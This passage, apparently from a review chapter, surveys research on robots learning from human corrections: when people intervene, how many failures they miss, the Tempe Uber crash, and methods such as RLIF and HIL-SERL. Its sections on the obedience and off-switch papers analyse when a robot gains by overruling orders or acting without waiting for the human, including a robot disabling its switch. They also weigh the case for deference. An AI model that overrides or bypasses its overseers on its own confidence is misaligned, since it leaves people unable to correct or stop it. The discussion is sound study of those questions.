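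A method that copies corrections as if they were optimal therefore copies a lot of fumbling. The size of the effect is less certain. A small movement in the wrong direction normally adds about two steps, one to make it and one to undo it. With 20 steps to go, that gives a score of 1.1, far below 3.16. Higher scores can arise when success is only a step or two away, or when the person drops the object. But they can also arise when the reference program is wrong about a state that was rare in its training, and corrections tend to begin in such states. The scores may therefore exaggerate how much worse corrections are than demonstrations.

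The reference may also undervalue a sound strategy that it never learned. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections often differed from what the robot eventually learned to do, and that by the reference's estimates the robot's final choice was at least as good. Yet both the people and the final policies succeeded about 70 to 80 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute the differences to the tasks having several solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A supervisor can't see the robot's whole policy, so she may interrupt a workable grasp from the right to begin one from the left. Her correction is reasonable by itself, but it is a poor one to copy into a policy that grasps from the right.

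Eight experienced operators are a small and unusual group. The study also fixed the arm's starting position and the target's position, and let participants move the gripper but not rotate it. Beginners with a real robot might do worse, while better controls might remove some of the fumbling.

### When people step in

These are also the recordings in which people tended to step in when the robot stalled, not after a single bad action. The researchers measured the robot's recent progress as

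progress = V*(state now) − V*(state k steps ago)

where V* is the reference's estimate of the optimal value of a state. With γ at 0.99, a robot that gets from 50 steps away to 40 steps away raises its value from 0.605 to 0.669, a gain of 0.064. If it spends those ten steps nudging a can without gripping it, the gain is zero. Takeovers followed declines in value as well as stalls.

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a simple rule for predicting interventions and tested it on recordings they had held back. The rule predicted 61 per cent of the interventions, compared with 45 per cent for a rule based on the quality of single actions. Its alarms were right 17.5 per cent of the time, about twice the 8.4 per cent for random alarms. Stalls therefore help predict interventions, but people put up with a lot of stalling, and much of what makes them lose patience remains unexplained.

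When a simulated teacher steps in affects which learning methods look good. HG-DAgger, which copies only the corrections, did comparatively well with a simulated teacher who reacts to each bad action. With a simulated teacher who reacts to stalls, six methods ranked in the same order as they did with four real people. A designer who tests only with a teacher who reacts to each bad action may therefore pick a method that works less well with real people.

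A second group of studies looks at what the timing of a correction reveals about the person's goal. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 3,585 corrections by 120 people. Each person spent about an hour watching a real robot arm put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour, and could take hold of the arm and guide it. The robot sometimes headed for the wrong hole or missed the holes altogether.

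Suppose the arm is carrying a shape and a person grabs it. The robot would like to know which hole she has in mind before she has finished moving it. It can use the place where she grabbed the arm and the direction in which she starts to push. The researchers added the timing. They trained a neural network to predict, for each possible goal, how likely a person would be to step in at each moment of the movement. They then weighted the two sources of evidence:

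P(goal | timing, place) ∝ P(timing | goal)^0.8 × P(place | goal)^0.2

In a hypothetical case, a correction at this moment is three times as likely if the goal is the red hole as if it is the green one, but the push favours green by two to one. The timing contributes a factor of 3^0.8, or about 2.4, and the push contributes a factor of 0.5^0.2, or about 0.87. Multiplied together, they favour red by roughly two to one.

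For corrections made in the first 90 per cent of the movement, timing and place together identified the goal better than either alone. When the very last corrections were included, adding timing made the estimate worse than using place alone, because people who waited that long usually grabbed the arm close to the right hole. If the robot waited to see where the person let go, timing did not improve the estimate.

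Most corrections came in the last tenth of the movement. When Wang and Fitzgerald later restricted the same data to corrections in the first 90 per cent, they kept only 876, about a quarter. Much of the silence before the late corrections was harmless, since a movement towards the wrong hole may begin like one towards the right hole. But a program that treats silence as approval would label nearly all of a failed movement as correct. Discarding the last second or two before the takeover, as Sirius does, might remove only part of the problem.

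The later study also provides separate support for the view that people respond to the history of a robot's behaviour. A program used that history to predict when a person would correct the robot, with an average error of about a second, and it did about as well for people whose corrections it hadn't seen before. Its predictions got worse when the researchers shuffled the order of the values it relied on. However, every movement in the data ended in a correction, so the program never had to predict whether a person would step in at all.

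### Waiting on purpose

People may correct a robot late even when they are paying attention. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. The researchers had recorded the robot's behaviour in advance, so everyone saw it get stuck in the same places. Each person could step in once per tunnel by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to.

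The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 people with some knowledge of robotics and the five with substantial experience. Novices tended to react to obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping near a wall. The more experienced people knew that the robot often freed itself, so they gave it time. Expertise accounted for about a tenth of the variation in timing left over by the other factors (partial eta squared 0.10). The figure for the choice of tunnel was 0.31, so the situation mattered more than the person's experience. The evidence for the effect of expertise is probably weaker than the published p-value of 0.006 suggests, because the analysis seems to treat the 108 tunnel runs as independent, although each person contributed four.

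If the pattern holds, a few seconds of silence from a supervisor mean different things depending on her experience. A novice who doesn't intervene when a robot stalls may not have noticed, whereas an experienced operator may have noticed and decided to wait. In either case, she hasn't judged the robot's current action to be the best one.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) models this kind of patience with a threshold, α. The teacher adds up the errors she has seen over a recent window and steps in when the sum exceeds α. If the window covers 30 steps and a car drifts slowly off course, adding 0.1 to the sum at every step, a teacher with an α of 1 steps in after 11 steps, and a less attentive teacher with an α of 2.5 steps in after 26. A teacher with an α of 4 never steps in, however long the drift goes on, because the sum never exceeds 3,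 but she would still react at once to a sudden error of 5.

The researchers asked their experts to become more tolerant as the robot improved, but delays also occurred without this request. Sometimes the expert failed to react in time, waited to see whether the robot would recover from a slow mistake, or took over too late to prevent a crash.

Zhu and colleagues found that robots learned less overall from late takeovers than from prompt ones. As with the jammed coffee pod, a late takeover shows the robot how to escape serious trouble but not how to avoid it.

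### How many failures people catch

People may still be good at preventing failures, since a teacher who steps in late and fumbles the correction can still save the task. The experiment with coloured shapes gives the best measure of this, because the researchers planned the robot's failures and knew exactly how many there were.

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each supervise 64 movements of a robot arm. Half watched a competent robot, which was heading for success in 75 per cent of its movements, and half watched a poor one, for which the figure was 25 per cent. The researchers report that people missed 2.8 per cent of the competent robot's failures and 11.3 per cent of the poor robot's. They had expected people to trust the competent robot and miss more of its failures.

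However, these rates don't match the paper's counts. Thirty people watched the poorly performing robot make 1,920 movements, of which 1,440 were heading for failure. If they missed 11.3 per cent of those and needlessly corrected 2.0 per cent of the other 480, as the paper reports, they made about 1,290 corrections, but the paper gives the total as 1,411.

The most likely explanation is that the labels on two sets of results were swapped. The paper also reports that 7.1 per cent of the competent robot's uncorrected movements ended in failure, compared with 4.1 per cent of the poor robot's. If these are instead the miss rates, and the 11.3 per cent is the share of uncorrected movements that failed, the numbers agree almost exactly for the poor robot and roughly for the competent one. In that case, people missed more of the competent robot's failures, as the researchers had expected. The difference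 was also short-lived, since without the first eight movements the two rates were 4.0 and 3.1 per cent, a gap well within what chance could produce.

The swap would also reverse the paper's advice to put less trust in a lack of correction when the robot is competent. About 97 per cent of the competent robot's uncorrected movements would have been successes, compared with 89 per cent of the poor robot's. People would have missed a larger share of the competent robot's failures, but it failed far less often.

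With either labelling, people caught at least 88 per cent of the failures, and probably around 95 per cent. The circumstances were favourable. The arm moved slowly, and people typically stepped in 13 to 15 seconds after it started. Anyone could see which hole matched the shape, and a push at the last moment was enough to prevent a failure. The participants had nothing else to do for an hour, and they believed the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded.

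Earlier successes shared several of these conditions. The expert who taught the kitchen robot without failure had two seconds to veto each proposal and knew the right answer in advance. Saunders and colleagues slowed down their video games and counted only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment.

Wang and colleagues could calculate the miss rate in the experiment with the shapes because they had planted the failures themselves. In ordinary supervision, a failure that nobody notices doesn't appear in the robot's record, so a designer can't work out the miss rate from the corrections alone. A designer could also plant mistakes during real work, as long as they were harmless.

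### When failures become rare

Even the competent robot failed about 16 times in an hour, often enough to keep a supervisor alert. But a robot that is nearly ready to work alone may fail only once a day.

A supervisor's attention fades during a long watch in which nothing happens. She also has less reason to keep checking, because nearly every check confirms that the robot is fine, and she may start to rely on it. When it does fail, she has to look up, understand the situation and get her hands to the controls before she can help. The operator whom Liu and colleagues timed needed about two seconds while watching closely, and someone who has been looking elsewhere will need longer.

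In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on people who monitor automated systems. They concluded that complacency, or failing to check automation closely enough, appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it. That may help to explain the low miss rates with the coloured shapes, where nothing competed for the participants' attention. The teacher in Plymouth, by contrast, began typing up her notes during sessions once she trusted the robot more.

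If a teacher pays less attention as the robot improves, the errors she misses can cancel out its progress. Suppose the robot makes a serious error in 10 per cent of its steps and the teacher misses 5 per cent of those errors. Errors then get through in 0.5 per cent of all steps. If the robot's error rate falls to 1 per cent but the teacher misses half the errors, the rate is still 0.5 per cent, and her silence is much weaker evidence that any single action was correct.

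It is still unclear how much the miss rate rises as a robot improves. Wang and colleagues compared two groups of people watching robots of fixed ability, and even the competent robot failed far too often to test how people cope with rare failures. Answering the question would require each person to supervise a robot for days, and there would still be very few failures to count.

### The crash in Tempe

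The best-documented case of a supervisor missing a rare failure is a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was walking her bicycle across a street. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the road was dry and lit by street lamps. The automated system was driving, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes.

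The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive's report on the investigation. But it never classified her as a pedestrian, and it kept switching between the labels "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", so it failed to predict where she was going. Uber's engineers hadn't designed it to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, which was too late to brake safely, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving.

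The police had concluded that the operator was watching a television show. Nation Thailand reported that the NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as her failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was "visually distracted" throughout the trip.

For 4.4 seconds after detecting the pedestrian, the system did not identify the danger. This is more than twice the reaction time of Liu and colleagues' operator, so a driver watching the road might well have had time to brake. The comparison is rough, because a sensor may detect someone before a driver can see them, and braking also takes time.

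Nobody could have told from the controls alone that anything was wrong with the supervision, because until the last moments the record of the drive would have resembled that of an attentive operator with a capable car. A program that treats a lack of intervention as approval would have counted the car's failure to slow down as correct behaviour, although the only person who could have intervened was looking at something else.

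The car's mistake in Tempe was also unusually hard to veto. A kitchen robot looks at the object it is about to use, and an arm visibly moves towards the wrong hole, but the car just kept driving as before. To a person in the driver's seat, a car that has misjudged a pedestrian looks the same as one that is about to brake. Much like the people watching the stalled robot in the tunnels, the operator would have had to decide how long to wait before intervening, but with a few seconds at most.

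The NTSB faulted Uber as well as the operator. It found that Uber had supervised its operators ineffectively and lacked adequate means of dealing with their complacency, and it attributed both failings to an inadequate safety culture. Public oversight was also weak. Arizona had set up a committee to oversee self-driving vehicles, but it met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, and state officials told investigators that they had collected no safety information from the companies.

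The NTSB recommended that companies applying to test self-driving cars be required to explain how they will manage inattentive operators. It also wanted the federal road safety agency to check whether companies monitor their operators' engagement adequately. The purpose was to prevent crashes, but monitoring would also help anyone who wants to learn from the recordings. If a camera shows that the operator was watching the road, the fact that she didn't intervene is at least some evidence about how well the car was driving. If it shows her looking at a phone, the designer can leave those minutes out of the training data.

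## Whether a robot should follow a teacher who may be wrong

If a person steps in late or fumbles a correction, a robot that copies her learns her mistake. But a poor correction may still be good evidence of what she was trying to do. Suppose she pushes the robot's arm towards the red hole and overshoots. The robot shouldn't repeat that movement, but the push makes it fairly clear that she wants the shape in the red hole. A designer can therefore have the robot infer the teacher's aims and pursue them. This becomes difficult when she gives an order that doesn't seem to serve those aims.

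A SPARC robot always does what the teacher clicks on. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that can refuse.

### Orders as evidence

In their model, the human orders an action at each step, and the robot then carries out either that action or a different one. Both want the same outcome, but only the human knows the reward, which is a weighted sum:

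R(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + …

The features φ are measurable properties of an action, such as how fast the arm moves or how close it comes to a laptop. The weights θ represent how much the human cares about each feature. The robot knows the features and has to learn the weights from her orders. For most of the analysis, the researchers assume that an action doesn't affect later situations, so its Q* is its immediate reward.

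A rational human always orders the action with the highest Q*. A noisily rational human orders action a with a probability proportional to

exp(Q*(s, a) / β)

where β is how erratic she is. In the kitchen example, baking the cake was worth 1, stepping away from the oven 0.92 and ruining the batter −1. With β at 0.5, she would order the robot to bake 53 per cent of the time, to step away 46 per cent and to ruin the batter 1 per cent. She often makes cheap mistakes and seldom makes expensive ones. As β approaches zero she becomes rational, and as it grows her orders become random.

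A blindly obedient robot carries out every order. The alternative is a robot that estimates the weights from all the orders so far, then takes the action with the highest estimated reward. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Milli and colleagues compare the two robots on two measures. Obedience is the probability that the robot carries out an order, and the "autonomy advantage" is the average extra reward the robot earns compared with carrying out the order.

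### How a robot can do better than its orders

A robot that learns only from a human's orders can still choose better than she does, because random errors in the orders tend to cancel out. Suppose the same choice between two actions keeps coming up, and the human orders the better one 80 per cent of the time. An obedient robot is then right 80 per cent of the time. A robot that goes with the majority of her orders, including the latest, is right 80 per cent of the time at the first order, 90 per cent at the third and 94 per cent at the fifth. After many orders it is nearly always right, and it refuses about one order in five, almost always with good reason.

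Milli and colleagues prove a general version. The best robot averages over all the weights that are plausible given the orders, and its expected reward is never lower than the obedient robot's. It is blindly obedient only if the human is perfectly rational. Other ways of estimating the weights give the same advantage in the long run if the estimates converge on the true weights. A robot can improve more on an erratic human's orders, but it takes longer to learn from them because each order is weaker evidence.

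The researchers favour a simpler robot that picks the weights that make the orders so far most probable. It follows the first order if any set of weights would make that order the best choice, so it starts out at least as obedient as any other robot that infers the reward. Nobody knows the β of a real teacher, but this robot acts the same whatever β its designers assume, because a wrong β only scales all the estimated weights up or down together.

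These guarantees depend on the human making errors in the way the model describes. Suppose she has misunderstood the task and orders the worse of the two actions 80 per cent of the time. The obedient robot is then right 20 per cent of the time, but the robot that follows the majority is right only 6 per cent of the time at the fifth order, and even less often as the orders accumulate. If a teacher keeps making the same mistake, more orders make the robot more certain that the mistake is what she wants.

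### When the robot's model lacks a feature

The robot can also be wrong about what a person might care about. Suppose a robot arm has three speeds, and speed is the only feature it considers when choosing between them. If the weight on speed is positive, the fastest setting is best, and if it is negative, the slowest is. Apart from a tie at zero, no weight makes the medium speed best. If a teacher orders medium because it is quick but doesn't spill the coffee, the robot will overrule her every time.

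Milli and colleagues simulated this problem with ten actions and ten randomly generated features. When they removed features from the robot's model, it obeyed less than it should have and sometimes earned less than a blindly obedient robot. When they added irrelevant features, it obeyed more than it did with the correct model, but it still eventually reached the full advantage over blind obedience. They therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

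They also propose a safeguard. The robot obeys a fixed number of orders, B, and for each one the program checks whether the robot would have followed it if it had seen no others. With the right features, the answer should nearly always be yes. So the program calculates

share = orders the robot would have followed / B

and lets the robot act on its own estimates only if this share exceeds 1 − ε, where ε is a small tolerance. Otherwise the robot keeps obeying. With B at 10 and ε at 0.15, a robot that would have followed nine of the ten orders passes, and one that would have followed six doesn't. In the simulations, a robot with a ten-order trial earned more than an unprotected one when features were missing, and did as well when none were.

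The check can pass a robot that lacks an important feature, because it looks at each order separately. Suppose the arm has only two speeds, and the teacher orders slow when a child is nearby and fast otherwise. Some weight on speed explains each order taken alone, so the robot passes even though it doesn't consider whether a child is nearby, which is what the teacher cares about most. It may then go fast past the child. The robot would also pass if the teacher chose between the two speeds at random, so passing is no evidence that she is a good teacher.

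### Pushes that the robot cannot explain

Milli and colleagues tested their robot only in simulation. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues studied missing features by having people push a real robot arm to correct it.

The arm carries a cup along a path that minimises a cost, again a weighted sum of features. When someone pushes it, the program works out what path the push seems to ask for. The usual way to learn from the push is

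new weights = old weights − α × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

where α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the only feature is the cup's distance from the table in centimetres, and α is 0.1. A person turns a tilted cup upright and happens to lower the arm by 5 centimetres. The program raises the cost of distance by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the robot starts to carry the cup lower. The cup is still tilted, because the robot has no feature for its angle, and now the person has to push the arm back up as well.

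To detect such cases, Bobu and colleagues measure how efficient the push was. Their program finds the gentlest push, u*, that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push, u:

confidence = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here ‖u‖ is the strength of the push, k is the number of directions in which a person can push (seven for this arm, one per joint), and λ is how much people are assumed to mind the effort. With λ = 1 and a push of strength 5, the confidence is 3.5 if a push of 4.9 would have lowered the cup just as much. If a push of 1 would have been enough, the confidence is only 0.15, since most of the effort evidently went into something other than lowering the cup.

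The program then multiplies the adjustment by a number between 0 and 1, which depends mainly on this confidence. The researchers calibrated it using pushes by 12 people whom they had told what to correct. If the number is 0.1, the penalty for distance in the example rises by 0.05 instead of 0.5. The arm still gives way to the push, but the push changes its later behaviour less.

In the calibration data, confidence was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). Twelve participants then corrected a robot that learned as it went. It carried the cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and it had the relevant feature in half the tasks. When it lacked the feature, the robot with the confidence estimate ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned fully from every push (p = 0.001), and its weights shifted around less (p = 0.0025).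 When it had the feature, neither measure differed significantly between the two robots. With only 12 participants, this is weak evidence that the estimate does no harm.

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimate (p = 0.0046). But their ratings of how well the robot completed the task and understood what they wanted did not differ significantly. This makes sense, because a robot that learns little from a push to level the cup still doesn't learn to keep it level.

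The method can also mistake one preference for another. In a separate experiment, 12 people moved the arm through the whole task while keeping the cup away from their own bodies. The robot had no feature for that distance. From one starting position, the program correctly found no good explanation for the movements. From another, some of the movements also happened to stay clear of a laptop, for which the robot did have a feature, and the program assigned high confidence to the explanation that those people wanted to protect the laptop.

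This complicates the advice to give robots extra features. The more features a model has, the more likely some combination of them will fit a correction by accident, and Bobu and colleagues expect such models to need many varied examples before the mismatch shows. They also acknowledge that low confidence may mean only that their model of how people push is wrong. A clumsy push to lower the cup can look much like a precise push to level it.

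### The off-switch game

If a robot can doubt what it learns from a person, it might also doubt whether to let her stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses that decision. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Waiting is much like a SPARC robot's veto window, except that a SPARC robot cannot skip it.

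If the human is rational and knows what the action is worth to her, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives. She allows the action if it is good for her and stops it if it isn't. As long as the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her, waiting is strictly better, because her decision gives the robot information it lacks.

Now suppose that she sometimes gets it wrong. An action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once yields 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, a good action goes ahead with probability 0.6 × (1 − e) and a bad one with probability 0.4 × e. Waiting therefore yields

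0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e

which is more than 0.2 if e is below 0.4. In general, when the action is more likely good than bad, waiting is better if the human errs less often than the action would be bad.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, if she errs 10% of the time | Waiting is better if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 20% |
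| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 5% |

A confident robot therefore has little reason to wait for anyone but a very reliable human, but this also depends on the stakes. If a bad action loses 10 instead of 1, and the action has a 0.95 probability of being good, then acting yields an expected 0.45 and waiting yields 0.95 − 1.45e, where e is the human's error rate. Waiting is then better unless the human errs more than about 34 per cent of the time.

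The teacher may also make one kind of error more often than the other. If she misses only 5 per cent of bad actions but blocks half the good ones, and the action has a 0.6 probability of being good, waiting for her yields 0.3 − 0.02 = 0.28, more than the 0.2 from acting without her. At a probability of 0.8, waiting yields 0.39, well below the 0.6 from acting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work with a noisily rational human and a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ². The benefit of waiting, compared with the best alternative, is then

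σ² × (responsiveness) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot)

Responsiveness is the average rate at which the chance that she allows an action rises with the action's value. The first term is what her judgement is worth to an uncertain robot, and the second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. They give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool without an adult. Offering the toddler a big red button would be irresponsible, because the car can be fairly sure that it should drive there safely, and a toddler pressing the button reveals almost nothing about whether it is doing so.

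Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, object that the normal distribution and the noisily rational human are unrealistic, and extend the analysis to other beliefs and other kinds of irrationality. The original game also involves only one decision, and the human is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might have reason to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

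### The case for deference and the case against it

The robot in this game compares its options using its own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose that, because it lacks a feature, it puts the chance that an action is good at 0.95 when the true chance is 0.6. The human errs 10 per cent of the time. The robot acts without waiting and earns 0.2 on average, when waiting would have earned 0.5. If its confidence had been justified, waiting would have earned only 0.05 less than acting. With these numbers, a robot that always waits does better overall if more than one in seven of its confident judgements is wrong in this way.

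Overconfidence is also hard to repair. People normally fix a robot's mistakes by correcting it, which doesn't work well if the robot discounts their corrections. The teacher who wants the medium speed can repeat her order without effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct". Too much obedience is easier to undo, since a designer can give an obedient robot more freedom later.

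A blindly obedient robot, however, carries out the teacher's errors along with her good orders, and can never do better than she does. The recordings by Teegavarapu and colleagues showed that these errors are not rare. Deference also takes up someone's time, because a person has to stay at the switch. A designer can make a robot more willing to wait by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this reduces the value the robot provides, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

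Part of the disagreement goes away if a designer treats obeying an order and learning from it as separate decisions. The robot arm in the experiments by Bobu and colleagues yields to every push but learns little from some. The person can always stop it, and her mistakes don't necessarily become the robot's habits. She still suffers the immediate effects of a bad order, and if the program wrongly discounts a good correction, she will have to keep making it.

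Milli and colleagues want robots to err on the side of obedience until their models are better, and eventually to judge for themselves when to obey. That seems right when designers chose the robot's features by hand and the teacher is a competent adult, but it is much less convincing when the teacher is the toddler in the car.

### Mistakes and unusual preferences

To discount a teacher's errors, a program has to distinguish them from preferences it didn't expect. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle this. They describe a person by a reward R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy:

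p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because there is always a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward is.

In her third session, the teacher in Plymouth refused nearly everything the robot proposed. She may have wanted a quiet robot and acted perfectly on that wish, wanted a talkative one and systematically done the opposite of what she wanted, or had no preference and refused out of habit. All three explanations predict the same taps on the tablet. If the program assumes she is perfectly rational, it treats everything she does as optimal because she did it.

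More data wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows the policy completely. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and the planner, and the explanations just listed are among the simplest. Reversing both the reward and the planner of any explanation adds almost nothing to the program's length, so an observer can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

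A sensible explanation would be that the teacher wanted to protect the children, felt rushed and refused too much. This explanation has to specify when she errs and by how much, so it is probably longer than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it.

They conclude that a program needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which it cannot learn from observing behaviour alone. Most readers would believe the Plymouth teacher's account that she dismissed more suggestions than she wanted to, but that assumes her diary is a better guide to her wishes than her taps on the tablet. People constantly make such judgements about one another and often agree, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions. According to *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), someone who knew a person's behaviour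 and exactly how she falls short of rationality could deduce her preferences.

This result weakens the case for letting a robot overrule its teacher. Milli and colleagues assume that the human is noisily rational, which is itself a normative assumption, and the robot's guaranteed advantage over an obedient one depends on it. Deference also requires an assumption, that people's orders usually serve their wishes, but this is fairly modest. A robot that overrules particular orders needs a reliable account of when its teacher goes wrong.

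Several researchers have tried to provide such an account. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), which predates the impossibility proof, describes a program that starts with a list of some possible shortcomings and infers them together with the person's preferences. The list covers false beliefs and a tendency to give in to immediate rewards. Someone who walks to a closed café, for example, may want coffee and not know that the café is closed. A few actions often fit several such explanations, so the program assigns a probability to each.

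Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, apply the same idea to styles of teaching. A robot has to sort screws into short and long, and a person shows it one short screw at a time. If she chooses screws near the borderline, a 3-centimetre screw means the limit is probably close to 3 centimetres. If she picks short screws at random, the limit could be much higher. Across 100,000 simulated users, a robot that inferred both the style and the limit made fewer sorting errors on average than robots that assumed one style for everyone. But the robot was given in advance the two styles that a simulated user could have, and it would not have that information about a real person.

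*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes an attempt to learn the planner itself by watching a person perform several tasks and assuming that she has the same biases in all of them. This narrows the possibilities, but the impossibility result still applies, so the researchers also assume that her planning is close to optimal. That makes it implausible that she wants the opposite of what she does, but it doesn't rule out that she never errs. A program that relies on this assumption could still mistake a teacher's habitual error for something she wants.

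## Learning from a teacher without assuming the teacher is optimal

A program that copies a teacher's corrections relies on her both to notice problems and to fix them, and she may be much better at noticing. Several newer methods therefore use only part of the information in a correction, or check the correction against whether the task succeeds.

### The takeover as a penalty

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) learns from the teacher's decision to step in, without assuming that what she does next is optimal. The paper gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies her learns to brake at the last moment instead of learning to avoid the situation.

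The reward has two values:

reward = −1 for the step just before a takeover, 0 for every other step

An ordinary reinforcement learning program then looks for the policy with the highest total reward, which is the one that gets interrupted least, so nobody has to define success at the task.

Reinforcement learning passes the penalty back to earlier steps. With the discount of 0.99 used on the real robot, an action 20 steps before an unavoidable takeover, or two seconds at ten commands a second, has a value of about −0.82. The robot that jams a coffee pod against the rim would therefore learn to avoid the first tilt of the gripper almost as strongly as the final push, and the designer doesn't have to choose how many seconds to discard. If the robot later finds a way to straighten a tilted pod by itself, the estimated value of tilting rises again.

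Luo and colleagues also prove a guarantee for imperfect teachers. In their model, the teacher acts according to one policy but judges the robot by the values of another, the reference. She usually steps in when the robot's action is worse than hers by more than δ, and seldom otherwise. The learned policy then satisfies

shortfall ≤ the smaller of the teacher's and the reference's shortfalls + δε / (1 − γ)

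where ε is how often the learned policy departs from the teacher or the reference, whichever is more. The corresponding bound for DAgger always contains the teacher's shortfall. Suppose the best possible total is 10, the reference earns 9 and the teacher 8. With δ at 0.05, ε at 0.2 and γ at 0.99, the last term is 1. The shortfall is then at most 2 with RLIF and 3 with DAgger.

The guarantee covers only a teacher who would not interrupt her own policy. It doesn't cover a teacher who judges well but acts badly, because she would keep interrupting herself, yet she needs the method most. The proof places the learned policy within δε / (1 − γ) of both the teacher and the reference, so in the example the teacher and the reference can be at most two units apart.

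The evidence for her case comes from simulation. The table gives scores for a simulated walking robot, on a scale where a standard expert scores 100. The percentages show how well the teacher's own policy and the reference perform the task.

| Teacher's own policy | Judging by a 10% reference | Judging by a 60% reference | Judging by a 110% reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34 | 67 | 103 |
| 110% | 79 | 86 | 109 |

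A clumsy teacher with good judgement produced a better robot than a skilled teacher with poor judgement, although scores varied widely when the teacher had poor judgement. HG-DAgger, which copies the teacher's corrections, scored only 12 with the clumsy teacher. All the methods started with ten expert recordings. Cloning those alone scored 44, so they can't account for the score of 103, but a robot without any good recordings might have done worse.

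On a real robot arm, the program started from five imperfect demonstrations. After about 20 minutes, it fitted a peg into a hole with a 1.5-millimetre tolerance in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding in 19 of 20 trials.

RLIF depends entirely on when the teacher intervenes. An error she doesn't notice brings no penalty, and if she stops watching, every policy gets the maximum reward. When simulated teachers intervened at random, the average score on a task of turning a pen in a robotic hand fell from 78 to 35. A robot that stands still also gets as much reward as one that finishes the task, unless the teacher intervenes, though people do tend to step in when a robot stalls.

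### Corrections as experience, with success as the judge

The usual way to judge a correction independently is to see whether it leads to success. Luo, Xu and colleagues built HIL-SERL, which does this on real robots, and described it in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024; published in *Science Robotics* in 2025). Jianlan Luo led both this project and RLIF.

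The program keeps two collections of data. One starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations and grows with every correction. The other holds everything that happens during training, including the corrections. Each round of training draws equally from the two, so human actions get a good deal of attention. But they get no credit for being human. The program moves its estimate for every action towards

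reward + γ × Q(next state, the policy's next action)

where the reward is 1 if the task is finished and 0 otherwise, and then adjusts the policy towards actions with high estimates. (The researchers also subtract a little for needless gripper movements.) Later success counts for less, so a fumbling correction that delays success should end up with a lower estimate than a direct one. Nothing in the training rule pulls the policy towards the teacher's action once the robot has found a better one.

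A second program, the success detector, detects from the camera images whether the task is finished. Luo and colleagues typically trained it on 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which took about five minutes to collect.

They tested the system on 12 tasks, including computer and furniture assembly. On ten of them, they compared it with HG-DAgger, using the same number of attempts and a similar number of corrections. The other two tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, are hard to correct midway. For those, they compared the system with policies cloned from 50 and 200 demonstrations. The table shows five of the tasks.

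| Task | Training time | Success with HG-DAgger | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
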